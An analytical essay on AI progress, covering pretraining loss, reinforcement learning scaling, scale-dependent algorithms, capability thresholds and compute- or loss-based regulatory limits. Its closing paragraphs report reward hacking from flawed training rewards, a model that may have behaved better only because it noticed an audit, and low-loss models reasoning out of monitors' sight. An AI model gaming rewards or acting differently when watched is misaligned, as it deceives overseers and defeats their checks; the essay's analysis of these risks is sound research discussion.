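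The break may also be partly an artefact. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the way OpenAI measured loss produced the shape of its curve. OpenAI measured loss only on code, and recent models train on more code than older ones did, so their loss on code could fall faster than their general ability rises. For a similar reason, Patel and Han avoided comparing their own models by loss on a fixed dataset. OpenAI also admits that its set of held-out code was small. The blog Don't Worry About the Vase describes an artefact as possible but unlikely.

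Some evidence from other models counts against Ord's suspicion. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, 2026) measured the loss of openly available base models on web text, code and a mixture of other material, all newer than the models' training data. The three sets of results correlated strongly, and choosing one over another barely changed the conclusions. OpenAI could settle the matter for its own models by publishing their loss on ordinary prose.

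A third explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved its problems all at once. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud, the base model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition together. On this account, OpenAI applied the accumulated improvements and, with far more computing power than its last big run had used, scaled up several times in quick succession. The dates fit, since five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 and outsiders think the largest training runs take three or four months. gw presents this as the ordinary explanation that other theories have to beat, without insisting that it is true.

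GPT-4.5 both supports and complicates this account. OpenAI evidently could train a better base model in early 2025, but its later releases up to GPT-5.2 used weaker ones, and it did not match GPT-4.5's loss again until GPT-5.5. If GPT-5.2's base was about as good as o3's, roughly a fifth of the fall in loss between February and November 2026 only brought OpenAI back to GPT-4.5's level.

A backlog would also make the acceleration look steeper than it was. By METR's fit, loss fell by about 0.117 in those nine months and by 0.044 in the two years before. The average over the whole period is 0.059 a year, which is 2.7 times the earlier rate, compared with seven times for the nine months alone. The earlier rate is low because it includes the two years when loss fell slowly.

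Anthropic provides a partial check, because it had no such gap. According to Techkoll, an update to Cotra and Denain's article says that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly, and that it had kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. This is consistent with much of OpenAI's break being catch-up. But Anthropic's apparent speedup also suggests another cause, since a backlog at OpenAI can't speed up pretraining at Anthropic.

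Catching up explains why the loss fell so fast, but not why the ECI did not rise to match. Explaining that still requires METR's hypothesis, an artefact in the loss, or an index that has become less sensitive near the top of its range. The last is plausible, since Kinniment and colleagues warn in their title that the capabilities they track are getting harder to measure.

### Two companies that sped up at different times

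The leading companies sped up at different times, which suggests that Epoch AI's faster line did not have a single industry-wide cause. In a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist splits the ECI frontier by company. The 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic did not accelerate that year, but its rate of improvement roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company held the frontier for a while after its own speed-up, which makes the combined line look smoother than either company's.

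The published scores support this, within limits. Anthropic gained about 13 ECI points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then 22 a year up to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. If the second period is extended to Anthropic's next record, a model from 1 September 2026 that scored 164, the later rate falls to about 18. Whether Anthropic's speed "doubled" therefore depends on which release ends the comparison.

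People have mostly explained the later break by the help that coding agents gave Anthropic's researchers, a claim METR has examined in a separate assessment. nostalgebraist suggests that it may instead have the same cause as OpenAI's break, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, arriving a year later. This explanation is simpler because it needs one cause instead of two. But Anthropic already had a reasoning model in February 2025, when Claude 3.7 scored 7.5 points more than its predecessor. The explanation therefore works only if Anthropic's reinforcement learning stayed fairly small until late that year, and Anthropic hasn't published figures that would show this.

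In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) had a Claude model redraw METR's chart of Anthropic's scores in several ways. One version that fits well has a jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger family of models than Opus, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one. A jump that comes with a larger model would be evidence for scale as a source of capability, but there are too few models to tell whether the scores show a jump, a steeper slope or a mixture of the two.

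The staggered dates still help to identify the cause. A flaw in the ECI, or new benchmarks that happened to suit reasoning models, should have affected both companies at once, so the cause was more likely something each company did on its own schedule.

The main obstacle to concluding more is that OpenAI did not divide its money between pretraining and reasoning at random. If reasoning looked like the better investment in 2024, the company would have put its effort there and let pretraining wait, which would have kept its loss flat. The flat years show that capability can rise by more than 20 points without much better pretraining, but not that pretraining would have produced slower gains with the same effort. The rapid fall in loss in 2026 suggests that pretraining still had considerable room to improve. The two companies are also not independent trials, since they read the same papers,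 hire from each other and aim at the same benchmarks.

Working out how much reinforcement learning, longer answers and better tool use each contributed would require more detailed data on each model, namely the compute used at each stage of training and scores at several fixed output-token limits.

Ivanov comes closest to holding pretraining constant across many models. He studied 19 open-weight reasoning models with 8 billion to a trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. His formula predicts a model's ECI from its release date and its base model's pretraining loss, and accounts for 90 per cent of the variation. At a fixed loss, ECI rises by 6.9 points a year (95 per cent interval 4.8 to 9.0), compared with 13.3 points a year for the open-weight frontier as a whole. About half of the progress (52 per cent, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent) would therefore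 have happened with no improvement in pretraining loss.

That share is smaller than OpenAI's flat years suggest, and is probably a better guide to what happens when developers work on both at once. But the release date in the formula stands for everything that improved with time. For open-weight developers, that includes training on the answers of stronger closed models, which a company at the frontier can't do. Ivanov is unsure whether the estimate applies to closed models, especially if their developers could no longer improve pretraining and put all their effort into other improvements.

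## Whether these gains depend on scale after all

A sceptic can accept the record up to 2026 and still argue that the gains depend on scale. Reinforcement learning and long answers both use computing power, so developers may only have moved compute from one stage to another. Reasoning and tools may need a strong pretrained model. Many of the algorithms behind recent progress may help only in large training runs. If these objections hold, a slowdown in scaling would eventually slow the gains from reasoning and tools too.

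### Reinforcement learning and inference also take compute

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* puts the growth in pretraining from GPT-1 to GPT-4 at a factor of a million. GPT-4.5 added another factor of ten, and developers then shifted towards reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning started from such a small base that it could grow much faster than the total budget for a while.

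Suppose a company uses 100 units of compute for pretraining and 1 for reinforcement learning. Multiplying the reinforcement learning by a hundred raises the total only from 101 to 200 units. At tenfold every four months, roughly the pace from OpenAI's o1 to o3, this takes eight months. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as total compute. If total compute grows fourfold a year, the next hundredfold increase takes 3.3 years. If each tenfold increase adds 10 points to a benchmark score, the score rises 20 points in the first eight months and then 6 points a year. Freezing pretraining at 100 units would help only briefly, since reinforcement learning could then grow sevenfold in the first year but only 4.4-fold in the second.

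Epoch AI described this limit in *How far can reasoning models scale* (2025) and expected reasoning training to reach it within about a year. The starting point was uncertain. Epoch AI put the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1 at about 6 × 10^23 operations, or 20 per cent of the compute used to pretrain its base model. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) give only 3.75 per cent for R1-Zero, based on DeepSeek's figure of 100,000 GPU-hours. If the two runs were of similar size, the lower share is more believable, because doing 6 × 10^23 operations in 100,000 GPU-hours would require about 1.7 × 10^15 operations a second on each chip, above the peak of about 10^15 that Epoch AI lists for the usual 16-bit arithmetic. The difference hardly affects when the limit arrives, though. If reinforcement learning compute grows tenfold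 every four months, it takes about three months to match pretraining from 20 per cent, and about six from 3.75 per cent.

The limit comes sooner when measured in spending rather than operations. Epoch AI assumes that pretraining uses 15 to 35 per cent of a chip's peak speed and reinforcement learning 5 to 20 per cent. At the midpoints of these ranges, a reinforcement learning operation costs twice as much as a pretraining operation, so spending on the two is equal once reinforcement learning uses half as many operations.

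The leading companies don't publish how they divide their training compute, but the coding-tool company Cursor has released some information. It reports in *Introducing Composer 1.5* that it scaled reinforcement learning 20 times further on the same pretrained model, and that post-training had used more compute than pretraining the base model. In November, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) compared the rising cost of frontier post-training with the cost of pretraining at the start of 2023, when pretraining was becoming too expensive for most researchers. At least one developer has therefore used up the one-time gain, and the largest ones may have too.

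Returns can also shrink while the compute is still growing. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how scores rise during reinforcement learning, and fitted the curve

score = start + (ceiling − start) / (1 + (midpoint / compute)^B)

The midpoint is the amount of compute at which a model has made half of its possible gain, and B sets how steeply the score rises. Suppose a model starts at 30 per cent with a ceiling of 60, a midpoint of 2,000 GPU-hours and B equal to 1. It scores 33 per cent after 200 hours, 45 after 2,000, 57 after 20,000 and just under 60 after 200,000, so the last tenfold increase in compute adds only about 2 points.

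A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of their longest run correctly predicted the next 50,000. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that the reliability of such predictions varied with the mix of training problems and the subject of the test, so a smooth curve for maths doesn't guarantee one for office work.

Reasoning does need compute, as the objection says, but moving compute from pretraining to reasoning speeds up progress if it achieves more there. Reasoning training more than quadrupled R1-Zero's score on a maths competition, to 71 per cent, using 3.75 per cent as much compute as its pretraining. By the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, spending that compute on more pretraining would have lowered the model's loss by about 0.2 per cent.

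Total training compute also seems to have grown too slowly to explain the gains. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, with about 4 × 10^25 operations. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26, which is less than 2.5 times as much. The largest models may be exceptions, but Anson Ho of Epoch AI also wrote in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. He thinks better data is the more likely explanation.

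The curves can also move. In Khatri and colleagues' baseline recipe, using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 52 to 61 per cent. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that reinforcement learning has probably become substantially more efficient since o1 and o3, and that the cost of reaching a given capability falls quickly. Developers can therefore keep improving their models after reinforcement learning has reached its full share of the budget, but more slowly than while that share was rising.

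### Whether a better base model makes reasoning training work better

Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other, and complements if more of one makes the other more valuable. A better road, for example, makes a faster car more valuable. If pretraining and reasoning are complements, every advance in reasoning depends partly on earlier scaling.

If these gains depend on scale, the same reinforcement learning must add more to a strong base model than to a weak one. A high final score on the strong model doesn't prove that it does, because the strong model also starts from a higher score.

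Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tested this by giving the same maths training to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, the error rate fell along a straight line when they plotted both error and compute on logarithmic scales. The slope of this line, k, measures how efficiently a model learns. With k at 0.05, ten times the compute multiplies the error rate by 0.89, and with k at 0.10 by 0.79. Larger models had steeper slopes, which fitted the formula

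k = k_max / (1 + N₀ / N)

Here N is the number of parameters, k_max is the steepest possible slope, and N₀ is the size at which a model reaches half that slope. If N₀ were 8 billion, an 8-billion-parameter model would learn at 50 per cent of the maximum rate, a 32-billion one at 80 per cent and a 72-billion one at 90 per cent. Tan and colleagues found this kind of flattening above 32 billion parameters. At low compute, the 32-billion model did better than the 72-billion one because it could complete more training steps with the same compute.

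Llama 3 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters followed the same formula. The largest Llama and the largest Qwen are almost the same size, but the Llama reached only about 50 per cent on the held-out problems, compared with about 59 per cent for the Qwen. The quality of a base model therefore depends on more than its number of parameters.

Khatri and colleagues found a similar advantage for size with a more powerful recipe. They trained a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, with 16 experts and 17 billion active parameters. It used a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute to overtake an 8-billion-parameter model, and its estimated ceiling was much higher.

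Shen and colleagues varied pretraining and reinforcement learning together. They trained 36 combinations on chess, using models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters, and fitted the law

score = f(pretraining loss) + g × log₁₀(RL compute / reference compute)

In this formula, f is the score at the reference amount of reinforcement learning, and g is the number of points added by each further tenfold increase. The value of g rose with the number of pretraining tokens and, more weakly, with model size, so the effects of pretraining and reinforcement learning did not simply add up. Fourteen checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter language model, pretrained mainly on maths text, showed the same pattern.

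Shen and colleagues also used their law to find the best split of a fixed budget between pretraining and reinforcement learning. The best share for reinforcement learning was about 20 per cent for a 50-million-parameter model and 28 per cent for a 680-million-parameter one. Starting reinforcement learning too early, on a weakly pretrained model, gave poor results. These percentages come from tiny chess models and may not apply to large language models, but one would expect both to get a substantial share if they are complements.

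The type of pretraining matters too. Cheng and colleagues gave identical maths training to a Qwen model and a Gemma model of similar size. Both improved at maths, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse.

Cursor's later models suggest that these gains do depend partly on scale. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush says that lower pretraining loss led to better performance after reinforcement learning. Cursor therefore began Composer 2 by further pretraining an open model, Kimi K2.5, on a data mix with plenty of code. In *Composer 2.5*, Cursor announces that it is now training a much larger model from scratch, with ten times the total compute. It would have little reason to pay for this if reinforcement learning on an existing base could give it everything it wanted.

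The evidence that reasoning and pretraining are complements is strong, but reasoning may still be able to advance faster than pretraining. The flattening that Tan and colleagues found suggests that a base model can be good enough to get most of the benefit of reasoning training. OpenAI's models gained more than 20 points on Anthropic's capability index between GPT-4o and o3 with almost no change in pretraining loss. GPT-4o's base model took years of scaling to produce, but once OpenAI had it, reasoning could advance a long way without a better one. Ho similarly says that reasoning training would plausibly have been wasted on a model like GPT-2 but became very important at the scale of GPT-4.

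### Algorithms that pay off only at large scale

Better algorithms are supposed to let developers do more with the same compute. An earlier analysis led by Ho estimated that pretraining efficiency improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the inventions behind this gain and concluded that most of it would not exist without large training runs.

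They began with a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models. They replaced its modern components with older ones and measured how much extra compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most components made less than a twofold difference. Together, the modern components and the switch to the transformer itself cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9, compared with 21.7 from multiplying the separate gains. Including estimates from other work for better data, tokenisers and mixture-of-experts models still left the total under 100x.

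Gundlach and colleagues then compared transformers with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. To reach a fairly easy target for loss, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer. For a harder target, it needed 29 times as much. The advantage grows with scale, so they extended the trend to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical budget for a notable model in 2023:

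| Change | Estimated gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early transformers | 352x |
| From Kaplan's balance of parameters and data to Chinchilla's | 3.7x |
| Changes whose benefit does not depend on scale | 2.6x |
| All together | About 3,360x |

The first two changes depend on scale and account for 88 per cent of the total gain, measured logarithmically. A small developer who adopted every invention since 2012 would have gained far less than a large one.

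Josephson (2025) came to a similar conclusion in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* from experiments on a small version of GPT-2. Three improvements that work at any scale gave a combined gain of about 3.5x, while published estimates of the transformer's gain in large models range from 10x to 50x. Josephson calls hardware and algorithms complements.

The figure of 3,360x rests on a long extrapolation. According to Ho, the LSTM runs used less than 10^17 operations, five orders of magnitude below the budgets Gundlach and colleagues applied the trend to. A small error in the slope therefore changes the figure a lot. The abstract of the conference version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives 6,930x, though the scale-dependent share stays close to 90 per cent.

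The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Suppose a developer trains ever larger mixture-of-experts models without inventing anything new. Efficiency appears to improve by 63 per cent a year relative to LSTMs, because the transformer's advantage over them grows with scale. But the gain over ordinary transformers stays at 2x, so the rate of improvement against that baseline is zero.

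In November, Davidson (2026) replied in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that this bias is small in the comparisons AI companies probably make. Davidson, who also led the 2023 survey of post-training techniques, was asking whether AI systems that automate AI research could improve rapidly without more hardware. Estimates of past algorithmic progress would be too optimistic for answering that question if they included gains from bigger training runs.

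In his example, which uses invented numbers, a company trains one model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the new model with the 2025 algorithms would have taken 10^26 operations, so the apparent gain from better algorithms is about 3.3x. To remove the effect of scale, the company should also train a model with the 2026 algorithms and only 10^25 operations. If the old algorithms would have needed 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match that model, the gain at fixed compute is 2.5x, and most of the measured progress would not depend on the extra compute.

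Davidson and Gundlach could both be right, because they compare over different periods. In Davidson's example, the measured gain is a third too high after one year. If an error of that size recurred every year for ten years, it would compound to a factor of about 18. The important figure is how much this year's algorithms improve on last year's at the same compute. Companies could measure it, and Davidson asks them to publish it.

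Patel and Han provide some evidence for gains that don't need scale. In an experiment with small models, they combined designs and datasets from 2019 to 2025, pairing old designs with new data and new designs with old data. The designs ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2. The earliest dataset had about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the latest drew on much larger web collections, with a trained filter to select useful pages. They compared the models by their average score on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

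The 12-fold gain from better data was largely independent of the 3.7-fold gain from better model design. The sum of a fixed effect for data and a fixed effect for design explained 88 per cent of the variation in scores. Better filtering therefore helped old designs about as much as new ones, and it helped at a scale that many university groups can afford.

Every model in the experiment was already a transformer, so the results don't contradict the transformer's importance. They suggest that after the switch to transformers, data was the larger source of progress in small models. The two gains multiply to about 44x over six years, or 1.9x a year, well below Ho's best guess of 10x a year for all software progress, which includes post-training. Scale-dependent gains could account for part of the gap.

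Patel and Han themselves warn against dismissing model design. Much design work makes larger runs possible by keeping training stable and within memory limits, and an experiment with small models can't show this benefit. Large models may also gain less from careful filtering, because they have room to learn from mediocre text. The experiment didn't test synthetic data, so it doesn't show how far data can keep improving once developers have used most of the good text on the web.

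Neither Gundlach and colleagues nor Patel and Han studied reasoning training, so their results apply to it only by analogy. Khatri and colleagues provide some direct evidence that its gains depend on scale. They found that reinforcement learning methods that look better with a small budget can end up worse with a large one. Larger batches of problems and longer answers, for example, slowed learning at first but raised the final score. A company that can't afford long runs might therefore reject the better method.

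### What would happen if pretraining stalled

Suppose capability depends on two quantities, the quality of the base model (P) and the quality of reasoning and tools (R), and both start at 10. A company can add 10 points a year between them. If it adds 5 to each every year, capability rises from 20 to 30, then 40, then 50 under all three formulas in the table below. Now suppose pretraining stalls, and the company puts all 10 points into R each year.

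| Year | Substitutes: P + R | Partial complements: 2 × √(P × R) | Strict complements: 2 × the smaller of P and R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 1 | 30 | 28.3 | 20 |
| 2 | 40 | 34.6 | 20 |
| 3 | 50 | 40 | 20 |

With substitutes, nobody looking only at capability would notice the stall. With strict complements, progress stops at once. With partial complements, progress continues but slows, with gains of 8.3, 6.4 and 5.4 points.

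The years when OpenAI's loss stayed nearly flat are a rough test of whether these gains depend on scale. Capability rose a great deal in that time, which strict complements can't explain. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, OpenAI's models gained about 24 points a year from GPT-4o to o1, 12 from o1 to o3 and 9 from o3 to GPT-5.2. Partial complements would produce a slowdown like this, but so would the end of the one-time growth in reinforcement learning. Each interval also lasted only a few months, and the scores are uncertain by a few points.

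The two explanations differ on what should happen when pretraining recovers. If pretraining and reasoning are partial complements, a better base model should also make further work on reasoning more productive, so capability should improve faster. OpenAI's pretraining loss fell much faster in 2026, but its index scores did not accelerate. Either the two are closer to substitutes than the controlled experiments suggest, or reinforcement learning reached its limit just as the base models improved.

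The effect of a stall would also depend on its cause. If developers ran short of good text, they could move compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning and inference. They would need enough suitable problems, but Tan and colleagues found that a model could train on the same maths problems up to 25 times without significant harm, while 100 repetitions led to overfitting. If chips or electricity ran short instead, pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference would all compete for a fixed supply. Algorithms whose benefits grow with scale would also stop adding new gains, so progress would slow even in a world of substitutes.

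## What counts as a capability threshold

How fast capability rises matters mainly because of the thresholds it will cross. People use the word "threshold" for three things. A *score jump* is a sudden rise in a benchmark score from one model to the next. An *adoption threshold* is the level at which a use becomes reliable or cheap enough for people to take it up. A *safeguard threshold* is the level at which a model could do so much harm that its developer should not deploy it without extra protection.

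Adoption and safeguard thresholds count as capability thresholds because something changes in practice when a model reaches them. A score jump is a change in a measurement and may have no practical effect.

### How smooth progress crosses a sharp line

Suppose a company pays a clerk $2 to enter an invoice. A model does the same job for 10 cents, but each mistake costs $20 to put right. If the clerk makes no mistakes, the model is cheaper when

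0.10 + 20 × (1 − reliability) < 2

which means a reliability above 90.5 per cent. Four successive models with reliabilities of 86, 88, 90 and 92 per cent would cost $2.90, $2.50, $2.10 and $1.70 per invoice. The company has no reason to use the first three and good reason to give the fourth all its invoices, although each model improved by the same two points.

The threshold also depends on the model's price. At $1.50 per invoice, a model would need to be 97.5 per cent reliable, so a price cut to 10 cents would make the 92 per cent model worth using without any improvement in its work. The threshold also differs between companies. At the 10-cent price, a reliability of 62 per cent is enough if a mistake costs $5, but the model needs about 99 per cent if a mistake costs $200. With thousands of different thresholds, adoption across an economy can be gradual even if each company switches all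 at once.

Safeguard thresholds work similarly. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes a test in which novices attempt a simulation of the core steps of a biological attack, with and without a model's help. Suppose 5 per cent succeed without help, and 7, 10, 13 and 16 per cent succeed with four successive models. A developer that sets the threshold at 15 per cent needs new safeguards for the fourth model, and one that sets it at 12 per cent needs them for the third. Either threshold reflects a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, rather than an abrupt change in the models' abilities.

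### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which seemed to be absent in small language models and to appear abruptly in larger ones. This was a safety concern because a dangerous ability might also appear without warning while the loss fell smoothly. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that such jumps can come from how researchers measure performance, in particular from their choice of metric and from tests with too few questions.

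Suppose a model does sums with five-digit answers and gets each digit right with the same probability, independently of the others. The chance that the whole answer is right is that probability to the fifth power.

| Accuracy per digit | Whole answer right |
|---|---|
| 30% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 3% |
| 70% | 17% |
| 90% | 59% |
| 99% | 95% |

As accuracy per digit rises from 30 to 90 per cent in steps of 20 points, the score for whole five-digit answers rises by 3 points, then 14, then 42. Errors compound in the same way over the steps of an agent's task. A researcher who marks only whole answers sees models that can hardly add, then one that usually can. A small test exaggerates the effect. At 30 per cent per digit, a model has a 78 per cent chance of scoring zero on 100 questions, and the researcher may conclude that it can't add at all. Marking each digit separately would show the ability growing.

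The jump may still matter to the user. Someone who has to pay a bill can't use a total with four correct digits out of five, so the all-or-nothing score is the right measure here, and a rise from 17 to 59 per cent is a large change. The metric objection shows that the model may have improved gradually and that a finer measure could have given advance notice, but it doesn't show that the change in usefulness is an illusion. However, the jump is not necessarily an adoption threshold. The company with the invoices needs 90.5 per cent of whole answers to be right, which takes about 98 per cent accuracy per digit, so it would still have no use for a model that scores 59 per cent.

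Later work supports a middle position. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) cites a claim by Du and colleagues that performance becomes predictable only after pretraining loss falls below a certain level. If so, some jumps reflect a real change in how performance depends on loss. The paper's experiments also complicated Schaeffer's own view by showing that a smoother metric does not always make results predictable. Multiple-choice results remained hard to predict even with the Brier score, a continuous measure that accounts for the probability the model gives each option. A jump in an all-or-nothing score is therefore weak evidence of a sudden change in the model until someone has checked it with partial credit and more questions.

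### Why one task is harder to predict than loss

The 2024 experiments also show where predictability gets lost. A scaling law describes the average probability a model gives to the correct next token. A multiple-choice score depends on something else, namely whether the correct option is more probable than each of the wrong ones. In this invented example, the rest of the probability goes to text that is not among the options:

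| | Correct option | Most tempting wrong option | Other two wrong options together | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 2% | 1% | 1% | Right |
| Larger model | 6% | 8% | 2% | Wrong |

The larger model gives the correct option three times as much probability, so its loss on that option falls from 3.91 to 2.81. But it gives one wrong option an even higher probability, so its mark drops from 1 to 0. Predicting the mark also requires predicting the probability of every wrong option, which an ordinary loss curve doesn't measure.

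Schaeffer and colleagues tested five families of models with up to 13 billion parameters and calculated, for each question, how closely the results within a family followed training compute. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90 per cent of questions. That proportion fell to 40 per cent when they measured the correct answer's probability relative to the listed options only, and it was lower still when they marked answers as right or wrong.

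A more optimistic result came from Apple. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skipped loss altogether and predicted benchmark scores directly from training compute with the formula

−ln(score) = A / compute^α

A and α are constants fitted for each benchmark, and scores on multiple-choice tests are first adjusted for guessing. Suppose α is 0.2 and a model scores 2 per cent. Five successive tenfold increases in compute would raise the score to 8, 21, 37, 54 and then 68 per cent. A smooth law can therefore include a stretch where the score seems to rise suddenly.

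Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to smaller training runs and used it to predict the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. Across twelve benchmarks, the predictions were off by 2 points on average, and by 5.6 points on a set of school maths problems.

The two results are compatible because Krajewski and colleagues predicted averages over whole benchmarks, in which the erratic behaviour of single questions partly cancels out, and trained their models in a consistent way. But their formula has limited value for predicting thresholds. They fitted it without the runs that scored less than five points above chance, because those scores were too noisy. It can therefore predict how an ability will grow once it is visible, but not when it will first appear, which is what someone worried about a dangerous ability wants to know. The experiments also covered only pretraining,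 so they don't show what reasoning training or tools would add.

### Thresholds set on training compute

Because abilities are hard to predict, lawmakers have set thresholds on the compute used in training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act use 10^26, as 机器之心 reports. Epoch AI points out the advantages of using compute: a developer knows roughly how much a model will need before training starts, an auditor can check the amount afterwards, and the figure means the same thing at every company.

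Compute thresholds are imperfect because the same training compute can produce very different abilities. If reasoning is worth a tenfold increase in training compute, as Ho and Berg estimated for early reasoning models, a reasoning model trained with 5 × 10^24 operations can match a model without reasoning trained with 5 × 10^25. Yet the reasoning model is at half the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, while the other is at five times the threshold. Tools can further raise the reasoning model's effective capability without adding training compute.

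Developers can also improve a model with compute that the rules may not count. Epoch AI notes that when developers distil a large model into a small one, current policies typically count only the small model's training. Generating synthetic data also takes compute, which for Microsoft's phi-4 equalled about a quarter of the pretraining budget. The EU's rules count this compute, but President Biden's now-defunct executive order on AI did not.

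A fixed compute threshold also becomes less strict over time for all but the largest training runs. If Ho's best guess of a tenfold efficiency gain each year is right, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take 10^25 next year. Lawmakers could lower the threshold regularly, but Epoch AI thinks this would probably not be enough, because the mix of training methods is changing too.

Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 operations to train. In IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, argues that a threshold at that level can miss capable models, and says it left an incident involving the model-sharing platform Hugging Face outside regulation. Since June, Anthropic has proposed a threshold of 10^25. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because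 the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objects that the lower line would raise costs for smaller developers and favour rich laboratories. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he estimates that leading models use roughly 10^27 operations, a hundred times the proposed cutoff. That figure is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's unless it describes only the very largest models. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) notes that because Anthropic said "most", its biggest models may have used more than 10^26.

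backslashN sees a further problem for international agreements that would rely on monitoring large computing clusters. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second at its peak and runs at 35 per cent of that speed does about 3 × 10^21 operations in 100 days. A developer would need some 33,000 such chips to reach 10^26 in that time, but only 3,300 to reach 10^25. The less compute a dangerous model needs, the more clusters inspectors have to find.

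Epoch AI suggests using compute to choose which models to examine. The objections above are weaker against this use than against using compute to predict what a model can do, as long as the compute threshold is low enough to include efficient models.

### OpenAI's proposal to limit loss

In November 2026, Pachocki proposed thresholds based on pretraining loss, which reflects better data and algorithms as well as compute. Developers would agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross the first until they reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning. He expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's scale but does not know what they will be.

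OpenAI is close to that range. Its unreleased November model has a loss of 0.732. If loss falls by 0.156 a year, as Cotra and Denain estimated for 2026, the company would reach 0.70 about two and a half months later and 0.68 after four months.

A limit on loss is appealing because nobody has to name the dangerous ability in advance. Developers can also measure loss before they start reinforcement learning, and unlike a benchmark score, it doesn't soon reach a maximum. But nobody knows which abilities come with which loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list this among the four difficulties that Pachocki himself acknowledges. The others are that loss is hard to compare between companies, that the limit ignores progress outside pretraining, and that nobody knows how low loss can go.

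Kaplan accepts that loss is an excellent research tool but has three objections to using it as a limit. One is that loss does not reflect what reinforcement learning adds. A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5, whose loss was 0.876, and allowed o3, whose loss was 0.902, although o3 scored 12 points higher on Anthropic's capability index. A safety limit needs an upper bound on capability, but Kaplan says loss tends to give only a lower bound (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*).

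Kaplan also argues that developers could make loss look worse without making the model less useful. Suppose a developer multiplies every probability its model produces by 0.97 and spreads the remaining 3 per cent over unlikely tokens. This adds about 0.03 to the loss, so a model at 0.69 would report 0.72 and escape a threshold that covers models below 0.70. The model would still prefer the same tokens, and the developer could remove the change later. An auditor would spot this, but Kaplan mentions subtler ways, such as changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training or testing on text in an unfamiliar format. Customers don't pay for low loss, so a company gives up nothing by reporting a high one. It would have to weaken its product or lie to lower its score on a capability index.

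Labs could disagree in good faith about a limit based on loss per token. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, points out that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token and would make its models look closer to a shared limit. OpenAI staff replied that adjusting for this is not hard. In the comments, Davidmanheim adds that loss is still harder to game than most plausible alternatives.

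Kaplan's remaining objection is that a limit on pretraining could push companies towards smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which he considers more dangerous. A flaw in how a training task gives rewards can teach a model to chase scores instead of doing what people intended, and Anthropic has thousands of such tasks. He cites an automated audit of four Claude models that went through post-training at about the same time. Scores for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest.

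That evidence is weak, because the largest model also showed the most awareness that it was being tested and may have behaved better only for the audit. OpenAI has also found that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan concedes this but expects the monitoring models to improve as well.

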